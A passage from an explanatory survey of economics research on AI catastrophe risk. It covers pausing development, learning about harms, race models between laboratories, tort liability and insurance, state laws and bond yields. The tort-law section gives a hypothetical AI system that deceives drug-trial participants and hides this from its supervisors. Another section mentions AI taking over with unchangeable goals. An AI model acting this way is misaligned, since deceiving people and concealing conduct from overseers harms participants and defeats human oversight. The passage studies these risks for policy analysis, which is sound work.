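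Attempts to slow down may also gain less time than they seem to. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) implies that if an industry's resources double every year, halving the share that goes to research delays any later milestone by at most a year, because the growth in resources makes up the difference. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that progress is sudden and more dangerous when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early and seems pointless might make people unwilling to pause again when it matters.

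In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom warned in a forum version of the paper that he had set aside the aim of minimising existential risk, along with other considerations that a final judgement would need.

### Waiting for news

In those models, people know how dangerous AI is and wait for it to improve, but they might also wait to find out how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which counts as a disaster in the model. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and they keep causing damage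 forever. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will come. In the numerical example, the initial probability is 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will eventually happen. If μ is the current value of that probability and λ is the disaster's yearly arrival rate, 5 per cent here, μ changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). After 20 years without a disaster, it has fallen to 8 per cent.

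A planner should let a sector switch when this year's gain in output is greater than

μ × λ × η × (the value of everything lost if the sector gets stuck)

where η is the probability of getting stuck, set at one half. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls. In the example, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The table applies the formulas to the two growth rates that Acemoglu and Lensman try for the new technology.

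| Year | Probability that a disaster is still to come | Sectors using AI, if it improves 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI, if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Apart from a short period near the beginning, AI spreads more slowly if it improves faster. In year 40, a sector where the damage would be three times output should switch to AI if AI improves by 2.6 per cent a year. AI then produces 27 per cent more than the old technology, while the expected loss from getting stuck is worth 19 per cent of the old technology's output a year. If AI improves by 3.8 per cent a year, the sector should wait, because the expected loss rises to 172 per cent and AI produces only 105 per cent more.

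Faster growth increases the loss from a mistake much more than the loss from delay, because damage grows as fast as the technology does. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the multiple is 500. The benefits of AI grow in the same way, but most of them lie far in the future, so a planner who waits a few years still gets nearly all of them.

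The result holds only if damages are large. In sectors where AI would remain worth using even after a disaster, faster growth makes earlier adoption better. The planner in the model is risk-neutral, so extra consumption never loses value. The discount rate must also be higher than the growth rate, or total welfare becomes infinite. Much of the difference between 71 and 500 comes from setting growth only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate. The model does not work for AI that permanently raises growth to 10 per cent or more, unless the discount rate is higher still.

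Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms will switch to AI too early if they bear only part of the damage, which a tax can correct. If the damage in a sector would be four times its output and firms would bear half of it, the right tax at the slower growth rate would start at 71 per cent of what the sector produces with AI. It would fall to 12 per cent after 40 years without a disaster. Where regulators cannot set a separate tax for each sector, they can at least keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer record.

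The planner in the model delays the use of AI while the technology keeps improving at full speed, so the result doesn't quite support what the pause letter requested. The model also fits extinction poorly, because its disaster leaves survivors who learn from the event and move every sector they can back to the old technology. Years without a disaster are reassuring only if the danger could have become apparent while few people were using AI.

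### Learning by using it

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a paper for the journal *Economic Policy*, Gans (2024) responds directly to the pause letter, objecting that regulators may learn nothing just by waiting. If harms appear only when people use AI, a pause delays both their discovery and the benefits of AI.

His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if it is harmful, and a planner multiplies second-period welfare by 0.9. The planner decides what share of the economy should use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this with probability equal to that share, so wider use brings more information.

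Without learning, the planner would adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, were below 25 per cent, the point at which the expected harm (4 × 0.25) equals the benefit of 1. If the planner can learn by using AI and withdraw it afterwards, adoption everywhere is worth 1 − 4μ in the first period and 0.9(1 − μ) in the second. The total is positive for any μ below 39 per cent. (The general formula in Gans's draft has a minus sign where it should have a plus, which would put this limit at 61 per cent.) The planner may therefore adopt AI to find out whether it is harmful, even when the expected harm in the first period exceeds the benefit.

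If the planner cannot withdraw AI, using it everywhere at once would reveal any harm too late to avoid it, so it is often best to start with part of the economy. Gans contrasts both cases with "lab learning", where researchers can discover harm without anyone adopting AI. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period, assuming a laboratory has an even chance of detecting real harm.

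| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | If the probability of harm is 20% | If it is 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They cannot learn | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By using AI | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using AI | No | 69% | 45% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In a laboratory | No | 0% | 0% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does, whereas in Gans's main model, they learn nothing unless somebody uses it. Both papers treat the absence of bad news as good news and the possibility of permanent damage as a reason for caution. When people learn only through use, a delay teaches them nothing, but if the damage would be permanent, a limited release may be better than a full one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, but leave the question to later research.

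Each assumption suits different dangers. Laboratories test drugs well because a drug has much the same effect in a trial as it does after it goes on sale. Gans thinks they are worse at revealing how people will respond to a product. Generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, or help them by providing personal tuition. A school is a better place to find out than a laboratory. He deliberately focuses on harms of this kind, such as automation, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which resemble those of earlier information technology.

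Extinction is the clearest exception to learning by use, because no one would be left to learn from it. People can learn about that danger only from less serious failures, such as the near-misses discussed in the previous section. This is a reason to prefer small, reversible releases to a sudden launch.

Testing before release is an option between the two. As Gans describes their work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study "beta testing", in which a developer learns about harm without a full release and can limit that harm by making the trial as small as possible. In the example with a 20 per cent probability of harm, a tiny trial that always revealed whether AI was harmful would be worth 0.72 to the planner. If the planner could not withdraw AI, the best partial release would be worth only 0.43. Guerreiro and his co-authors also find that developers have less incentive to test than would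 be best for society. A small trial can miss a danger that appears only when millions of people use a system, or when the system is powerful enough to do serious damage.

### Growing out of danger

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They start with "state risk", a danger that depends on the technology the world already has. For example, a world with nuclear weapons runs some risk every year that it lacks a reliable way to prevent their use.

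Suppose that humanity has to pass through three stages of technology before it is safe, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year. If each stage lasts 20 years, the chance of getting through all three is 90 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts 10 years and the chance is 95 per cent, even though the most dangerous stage arrives sooner. If progress stops at the first stage, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year forever and catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to the world of 1924 would not help either, because although it may have been much safer than today's, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

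All this assumes that a safer stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think wealth makes one likely. In their model, A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄, α and β are positive constants and β is greater than both α and 1. Technology always makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But a planner changes x as people get richer. When they are poor, an extra unit of consumption matters a great deal and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of it, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that increases as a country industrialises and declines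 once it can afford to clean up.

Jones had developed much of the idea in *Life and Growth* (2016), where he argued that as people become richer, it can be right to slow growth or direct research towards saving lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that in Jones's model, and in a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, inventors choose between ordinary technology and technology that makes people safer. Rich societies shift towards the second kind. Jones used this idea to explain why growth might slow, while Aschenbrenner used it to argue that growth could shorten the dangerous period.

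In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate and the growth rate are both 2 per cent. The hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today, rises for another 25 years or so, and then declines. The chance of surviving for ever is 65 per cent. If technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead, humanity would skip ten dangerous years, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

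With these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4 per cent a year, while x, the share of potential output that people consume, falls by 1.2 per cent a year. After a century at that rate, the share would be 70 per cent lower, a far larger sacrifice than even Jones's safety budgets. Consumption would still grow, but at 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2.

### Danger from each year and danger from each advance

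Danger may instead come from developing something new. A laboratory might switch on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict, and if it proves harmless, the danger is over. This is called transition risk, and it need not depend on how long people wait between experiments. If humanity runs 20 experiments and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them all, whether they take 20 years or 200.

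Haste may make each experiment riskier. In slides presented in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this with a hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1), because each year is 2^ζ times as dangerous but there are half as many years. Speed makes no difference to the total risk if ζ is 1, while doubling the speed doubles the risk if ζ is 2. These figures hold safety policy constant, but people who expect a richer future might take more care.

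| Source of danger | Effect of going slower |
|---|---|
| Each year spent with existing technology | Total risk rises |
| Each new advance, however fast they come | Total risk stays the same, unless progress stops for good |
| Each new advance, more so when people rush | Total risk falls |

The world probably faces all of these. Suppose that at today's pace, total state risk is 1 per cent and total transition risk is 4 per cent, and that ζ is 2. At half today's pace, state risk doubles to 2 per cent and transition risk halves to 2 per cent, so the total falls from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. At a quarter of today's pace, the total is back to 5 per cent. If the two starting figures were swapped, the best pace would be twice today's.

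In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage from that version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they accept that transition risk can limit the best rate, but argue that the rate "remains positive" as long as there is any state risk. This is a strong argument against stopping technology permanently, but a weaker one against a pause, because the best rate in the example above is positive but half of today's.

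AI poses both state risks and transition risks. A model that can help people design a deadly virus creates a state risk for as long as anyone can use it and defences remain poor. The first system able to overpower humanity creates a transition risk. Delaying such a system lowers overall risk if its makers use the time to learn how to control it, but raises overall risk if the main threat comes from AI that people already have.

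### When growth does not bring safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results assume that all technology accelerates together, but the two also give an example in which safety does not speed up with the rest. The hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor. This factor shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of time as people improve their institutions, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain. Faster AI without faster progress on safety looks more like this example than like a general acceleration. For the same reason, it can be safer to speed up vaccines and slow down work on new pathogens than to speed up or slow down science as a whole.

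The model's result also depends on the value of γ. If γ is 1 or less, the chance of surviving forever is zero even with the best policy, because people's desire for more consumption never weakens enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite research that puts γ above 1. But the studies of safety spending that Lashkari used to criticise Jones imply values between 0.3 and 0.8, and those studies measure the behaviour this argument relies on.

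An early version, Aschenbrenner's draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), drew two other objections. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad considered the draft the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but criticized it for linking risk to consumption when technology is the more plausible cause. The later model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which its authors think answers this criticism. Carl Shulman, commenting on the draft, objected that it assumes one planner for the whole world, whereas rivalry can keep countries taking risks however rich they become.

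Growiec and Prettner raise a problem specific to AI. People spend more on safety as they come to recognise a danger, but by then an AI may have taken over, with goals that can no longer be changed. A society that expects to become careful once it is richer must still be in control at that point. Otherwise, humans would experience only the rising part of the Kuznets curve.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching a superintelligent system against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. A planner who wants to maximize humanity's chance of survival should wait as long as each year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept, and worried that people who care mainly about their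 own survival would accept a higher one.

Suppose that launching AI today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that this falls by a tenth every year. People who want to live as long as possible should launch at once under Bostrom's death rates, but wait about 8 years under Jones's. Ord's estimates put the risk of existential catastrophe from everything except AI at about 0.08 per cent a year. If a successful launch would remove all of that risk, a planner who wanted only to prevent extinction should wait about 25 years. But if weaker AI systems already on the market raised the background risk to 1 per cent a year, that planner should wait only 16 months.

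## Why private incentives may produce too little safety

The planners in these models weigh all of AI's benefits against all of its dangers. In reality, a few competing companies decide how fast to develop AI and how careful to be, and the governments that might restrain them also compete with each other.

Andrew Leigh, the economist and government minister who gave the Australian Treasury lecture, expects markets left alone to produce too little protection against extinction. He writes the probability of extinction as p(A, D), which rises with A and falls with D. A is the stock of dangerous capability, such as more powerful and autonomous AI models. D is defensive capacity, which includes alignment research, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release. Companies profit mainly from dangerous capability, while rivals and future generations receive much of the benefit of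 defensive capacity. People not yet born cannot vote, buy insurance or sue, so nobody earns anything by protecting them.

He doubts that politics will make up for this shortfall in safety. A government that prevents a disaster has little to show for it, and voters gain almost nothing by studying a danger they can't influence individually.

### Two firms in a race

Suppose two firms are competing to build a powerful AI. Each has a business worth $100 billion, and the winner gains another $100 billion. The winner's AI has a 2 per cent chance of destroying both firms if the winner has been careful, and a 20 per cent chance if it has cut corners. Firms that are equally careful are equally likely to win, but one that cuts corners against a careful rival wins nine times out of ten. The table shows what a firm can expect to be worth, in billions of dollars.

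| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 147 | 92 |
| Firm cuts corners | 154 | 120 |

If both firms are careful, each has a 98 per cent chance of surviving and an even chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of 0.98 × 150, or 147. But whatever its rival does, each firm is better off cutting corners. Both therefore cut corners, which lowers each firm's expected payoff to 120 and leaves a 20 per cent risk of disaster. A single owner of both firms would choose caution. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Jones used the term for the AI race when he spoke to Gilson.

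### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest c − s wins. Giving up all safety therefore helps a team as much as gaining one unit of capability. A team's utility is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival building safe AI as bad as a disaster.

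Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

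If the teams know one another's capabilities, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20 per cent chance of success to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, where the second team cannot overtake it even by taking no precautions. The table applies the formulas with μ set to 2.

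| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But more teams can lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste. With the importance of capability (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

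Knowledge is dangerous in this model partly because teams take more risks when they discover they are close rivals. But each team chooses its safety level only once. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other and keep advancing until they decide to stop. If a firm can see at once that its rival has stopped, competition cannot push the technology beyond a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. If firms learn this too slowly, both may keep advancing until disaster strikes. Secrecy about a laboratory's capabilities may therefore reduce the risk, while secrecy about whether it has stopped increases it.

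### How much the race adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why laboratories develop AI too fast. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates, and each hopes to take a commercial prize from the others. In the model's starting scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75 per cent risk of catastrophe on the way. If a single rule set the pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent.

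If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12 per cent. If the laboratories still competed for the prize but each took full account of the danger from its own research, it would fall to 33 per cent. The prize therefore appears to matter more than the laboratories' failure to account fully for that danger, although Gan chose the prize's strength to reproduce the assumed racing speed. The risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories instead of three, and 81 per cent with four.

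A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. But in Gan's model with three laboratories, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it. Otherwise they speed up or stay at the same pace.

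In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) joined the US government in a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, if every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, and it would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster.

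### Free-riding between countries

Governments face a similar problem, because a country that prevents extinction protects everyone else too. Suppose a safety programme costs $30 billion and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000. At $7.5 million per life, the programme is worth $25.5 billion to 340 million Americans, so the United States would not pay for it alone. European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as high, according to Chevalier. The programme is worth about $17 billion to the European Union's 450 million people, so the EU would not pay for it alone either. Yet both would gain by sharing the cost. If the programme cost only $20 billion, the United States would be willing to pay for all of it, and Europe could have the protection for free.

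Chevalier thinks limiting AI development could have worse results than funding alignment research. A country that free-rides on American alignment research does not undo its benefits. But if the United States restrained its own companies, countries in greater need of quick economic gains might take bigger risks and cancel some of the benefit of that restraint.

Leigh hopes that shared norms and the international network of AI safety institutes, which work together on research and testing, will reduce the problem. He suggests that a country of Australia's size specialise in one area, such as biosecurity or evaluating AI systems. Specialising would make its contribution more useful but would not stop other countries from contributing nothing.

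### Why liability fails for extinction

Economists usually recommend charging whoever creates an externality, and liability law does this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, but the company's is only $10 billion, so it would reject a $20 billion safety measure that removed the danger. The threat of a lawsuit disappears in the case of extinction, because no claimants or courts would remain.

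*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making companies pay punitive damages for near-misses. In its example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each an extra $20 million in punitive damages. Companies that expected such awards would have a reason to prevent catastrophes for which nobody could ever sue them.

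Damages equal to the expected loss, awarded after a near-miss, are too low if most dangerous systems never produce a near-miss. If only one in ten does, a company that creates a $2 billion expected loss can expect to pay just $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion. For extinction, at $7.5 million per life, a 0.2 per cent chance of killing 340 million Americans is an expected loss of $5.1 trillion, more than any company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion could pay in full only if the risk were below about 1 in 2,550.

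US courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. In the drug-trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. He also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under ordinary negligence law, a company has to follow established safety practices but has no reason to invent better ones.

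A jury would still have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before a failure has provided any evidence about the system. A more serious problem is that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this and says damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is related to the large one.

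### Insurance and a tax on chips

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to cover itself. Reckless companies would therefore have to pay for the risk before anything went wrong, and the insurer, as a more cautious firm, would have a say in whether the system was released. But an insurer does not expect to pay claims after human extinction either, so it has no reason to charge for that risk. Compulsory insurance therefore depends on near-miss damages to make extinction risk expensive.

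The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required US nuclear plant operators to buy insurance but capped their liability. Weil opposes a cap for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants AI developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes.

Jones suggested to Gilson that a tax on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most advanced AI, could fund safety research. If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $200 billion on AI chips in 2025, a little over half of their capital investment, a 1 per cent tax would have raised $2 billion. That is at least twice what companies and philanthropists spent on AI safety that year.

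The tax would do less to change how companies behave. Each firm in the earlier example would still gain by cutting corners if both paid the same tax however careful they were. Weil argues that AI risk is harder to tax directly than carbon dioxide. A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it, but no one can easily measure how much danger a particular decision in a laboratory creates. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing would make many productive uses of AI more expensive. It was responding to taxes proposed because of AI's effect on jobs, and the objection is weaker against a rate of 1 per cent.

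### What state laws require

US state laws rely mostly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that from January 2027 New York will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. California already requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

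These fines are tiny compared with the rewards for winning a race. In the two-firm example, the penalty for cutting corners would have to be about $7 billion to keep a firm careful if its rival is careful, and about $28 billion if its rival is not. New York's maximum fine for a first violation equals 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. The reports and audits may matter more than the fines, because courts could use them to assess near-misses and insurers to set premiums.

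### Developers would die too

Critics of these models point out that people who run AI companies do not want to die. Suppose each firm in the example counts its owners' lives and so values what a disaster would destroy at $500 billion instead of $100 billion. Each firm now does better by being careful if its rival is careful ($539 billion versus $481 billion), but still does better by cutting corners if its rival cuts corners ($440 billion versus $419 billion). In the second case, a careful firm would still face most of the danger from its rival's AI and would probably lose the prize as well.

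This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. A firm in this position should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 27 per cent likely to be careful too. If it valued what a disaster would destroy at $200 billion, that threshold would be 74 per cent.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* applies this reasoning to a joint pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side gains by breaking the pause once the risk of disaster is above 10 per cent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, that threshold falls to 1 per cent. Such an agreement needs a way to verify that both sides are complying, but it may not need punishments for breaking it.

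Public statements by AI executives fit this account. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and replied "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that trust each other too little race to disaster even though each would stop if the other did.

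Fear of death therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a catastrophe that hits everyone does not affect a competitor's choice between racing and standing aside, because the competitor would suffer it either way. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. Jones adds that each laboratory may believe it is safer than the others. A developer who hopes that AI will cure ageing has another reason to hurry.

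### Reliable products and protected incumbents

Developers also have to sell products that work, and a reader commenting on *AI arms race* gives this as a reason to expect some attention to safety. Customers will abandon a coding assistant that deletes their files, but they have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. Suppose that each customer who chooses a safer model lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, that reduction is worth less than a thousandth of a cent to the customer but $2,550 to the United States as a whole.

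Regulation could also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million audit takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $500 million, but 0.01 per cent at one with sales of $50 billion. New York's revenue threshold exempts smaller firms, though it may discourage them from growing past it. Established companies that ask for regulation may want to keep newcomers out. They may also want a rule that lets them be careful without falling behind, which is how Bueno de Mesquita interprets some of these requests.

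In most race models, having fewer competitors makes the race safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out might reduce extinction risk while raising prices. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms but increases it when there are many. They also suggest that a cautious public laboratory could encourage private ones to slow down. Leigh warns that a company or government with far more capable AI than anyone else could escape both competition and political control. Reducing the number of competitors could therefore make an accident less likely but a permanent concentration of power more likely.

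## What asset prices reveal about expected catastrophe

To judge what people expect from AI, some economists prefer to look at bond and share prices, because investors lose money when they misjudge the future. They put less weight on statements from AI companies, which have reasons to promote their products, and from governments, which have reasons to sound calm. These economists argue that if investors expected AI to end the world or transform it within a few decades, the clearest sign would be a large rise in long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

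### Why hope and fear both raise interest rates

People save so that they can consume more later. In the utility function that Jones uses, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone who consumes c. A saver who lends a dollar for a year at a real rate of r gets back e^r dollars. Those dollars are worth less to the saver if the saver is impatient (ρ), might not be alive to spend them (δ) or will be richer by then and need them less. If consumption grows at rate g, the saver is indifferent between spending and lending when

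c^(−γ) = e^(r − ρ − δ) × (c e^g)^(−γ)

Cancelling c and taking logarithms gives

r = ρ + γg + δ

At any lower rate, people would rather borrow than lend, and competition for loans would push the rate up. The table sets ρ at 1 per cent.

| What people expect | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% growth, no danger | 2% | 3% |
| 5% growth, no danger | 6% | 11% |
| 30% growth, no danger | 31% | 61% |
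| 1% growth, 10% chance of extinction each year | 12% | 13% |

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the 31 per cent case as its benchmark for AI that goes well. Someone who expects to become rich soon, or to die soon, has little reason to save.

Few investors are certain whether humanity will survive. Suppose humanity has a probability p of dying out before a bond matures in T years. The bond's price should fall by a fraction p. Its yield, the yearly return to a buyer who holds it to maturity, should rise by −ln(1 − p)/T.

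| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year yield | Added to a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 1.05 points | 0.35 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A chance of explosive growth that begins well before the bond matures gives almost the same figures as a chance of extinction. Ten years of 30 per cent annual growth would raise consumption 14-fold. With γ at 2, an extra dollar would then be worth 1/190 of what it is worth today, so a bond payment would be nearly as useless as one due after extinction. We therefore cannot tell from a high yield whether investors have extinction or explosive growth in mind.

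### Real rates and growth in 89 countries

Chow and his co-authors first made the argument in January 2023, in a forum post called *AGI and the EMH*. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors can know. At the time, the real yield on 10-year US government bonds was 1.6 per cent. They noted that in autumn 2021 Britain had even sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4 per cent. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within about ten years and thought it unlikely for decades after that. Anyone who disagreed had to believe that markets were badly wrong and that investors were missing out on about $1 trillion.

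The argument requires real interest rates to rise with expected growth, but earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. Chow and colleagues suspected poor measurement, because most researchers had estimated real rates by subtracting an inflation forecast based on past inflation from nominal rates. They instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and professional forecasts of inflation and growth for 89 countries.

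Real rates on inflation-linked bonds were about 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point of expected growth. Estimates based on changes over time averaged 0.53 points. At that rate, an increase in expected growth from 1 to 30 per cent would raise real rates by about 15 points, although the data contain no increase close to that size. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates.

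The evidence on extinction is less direct, because there are no market data from a time when people widely expected it. Chow and colleagues instead cite studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show how many people would need to fear AI before interest rates moved.

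### Real yields in late 2026

Real yields have risen a long way since the forum post. The 10-year US real yield was 2.91 per cent on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). A few days later, Lange (2026) put it at 2.95 per cent in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (TIPS are the US government's inflation-linked bonds). The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58 per cent in December 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It reached 3.02 per cent on 20 August, which Kotok (2026) calls a "generational rarity" in *The Scott Bessent Trade*.

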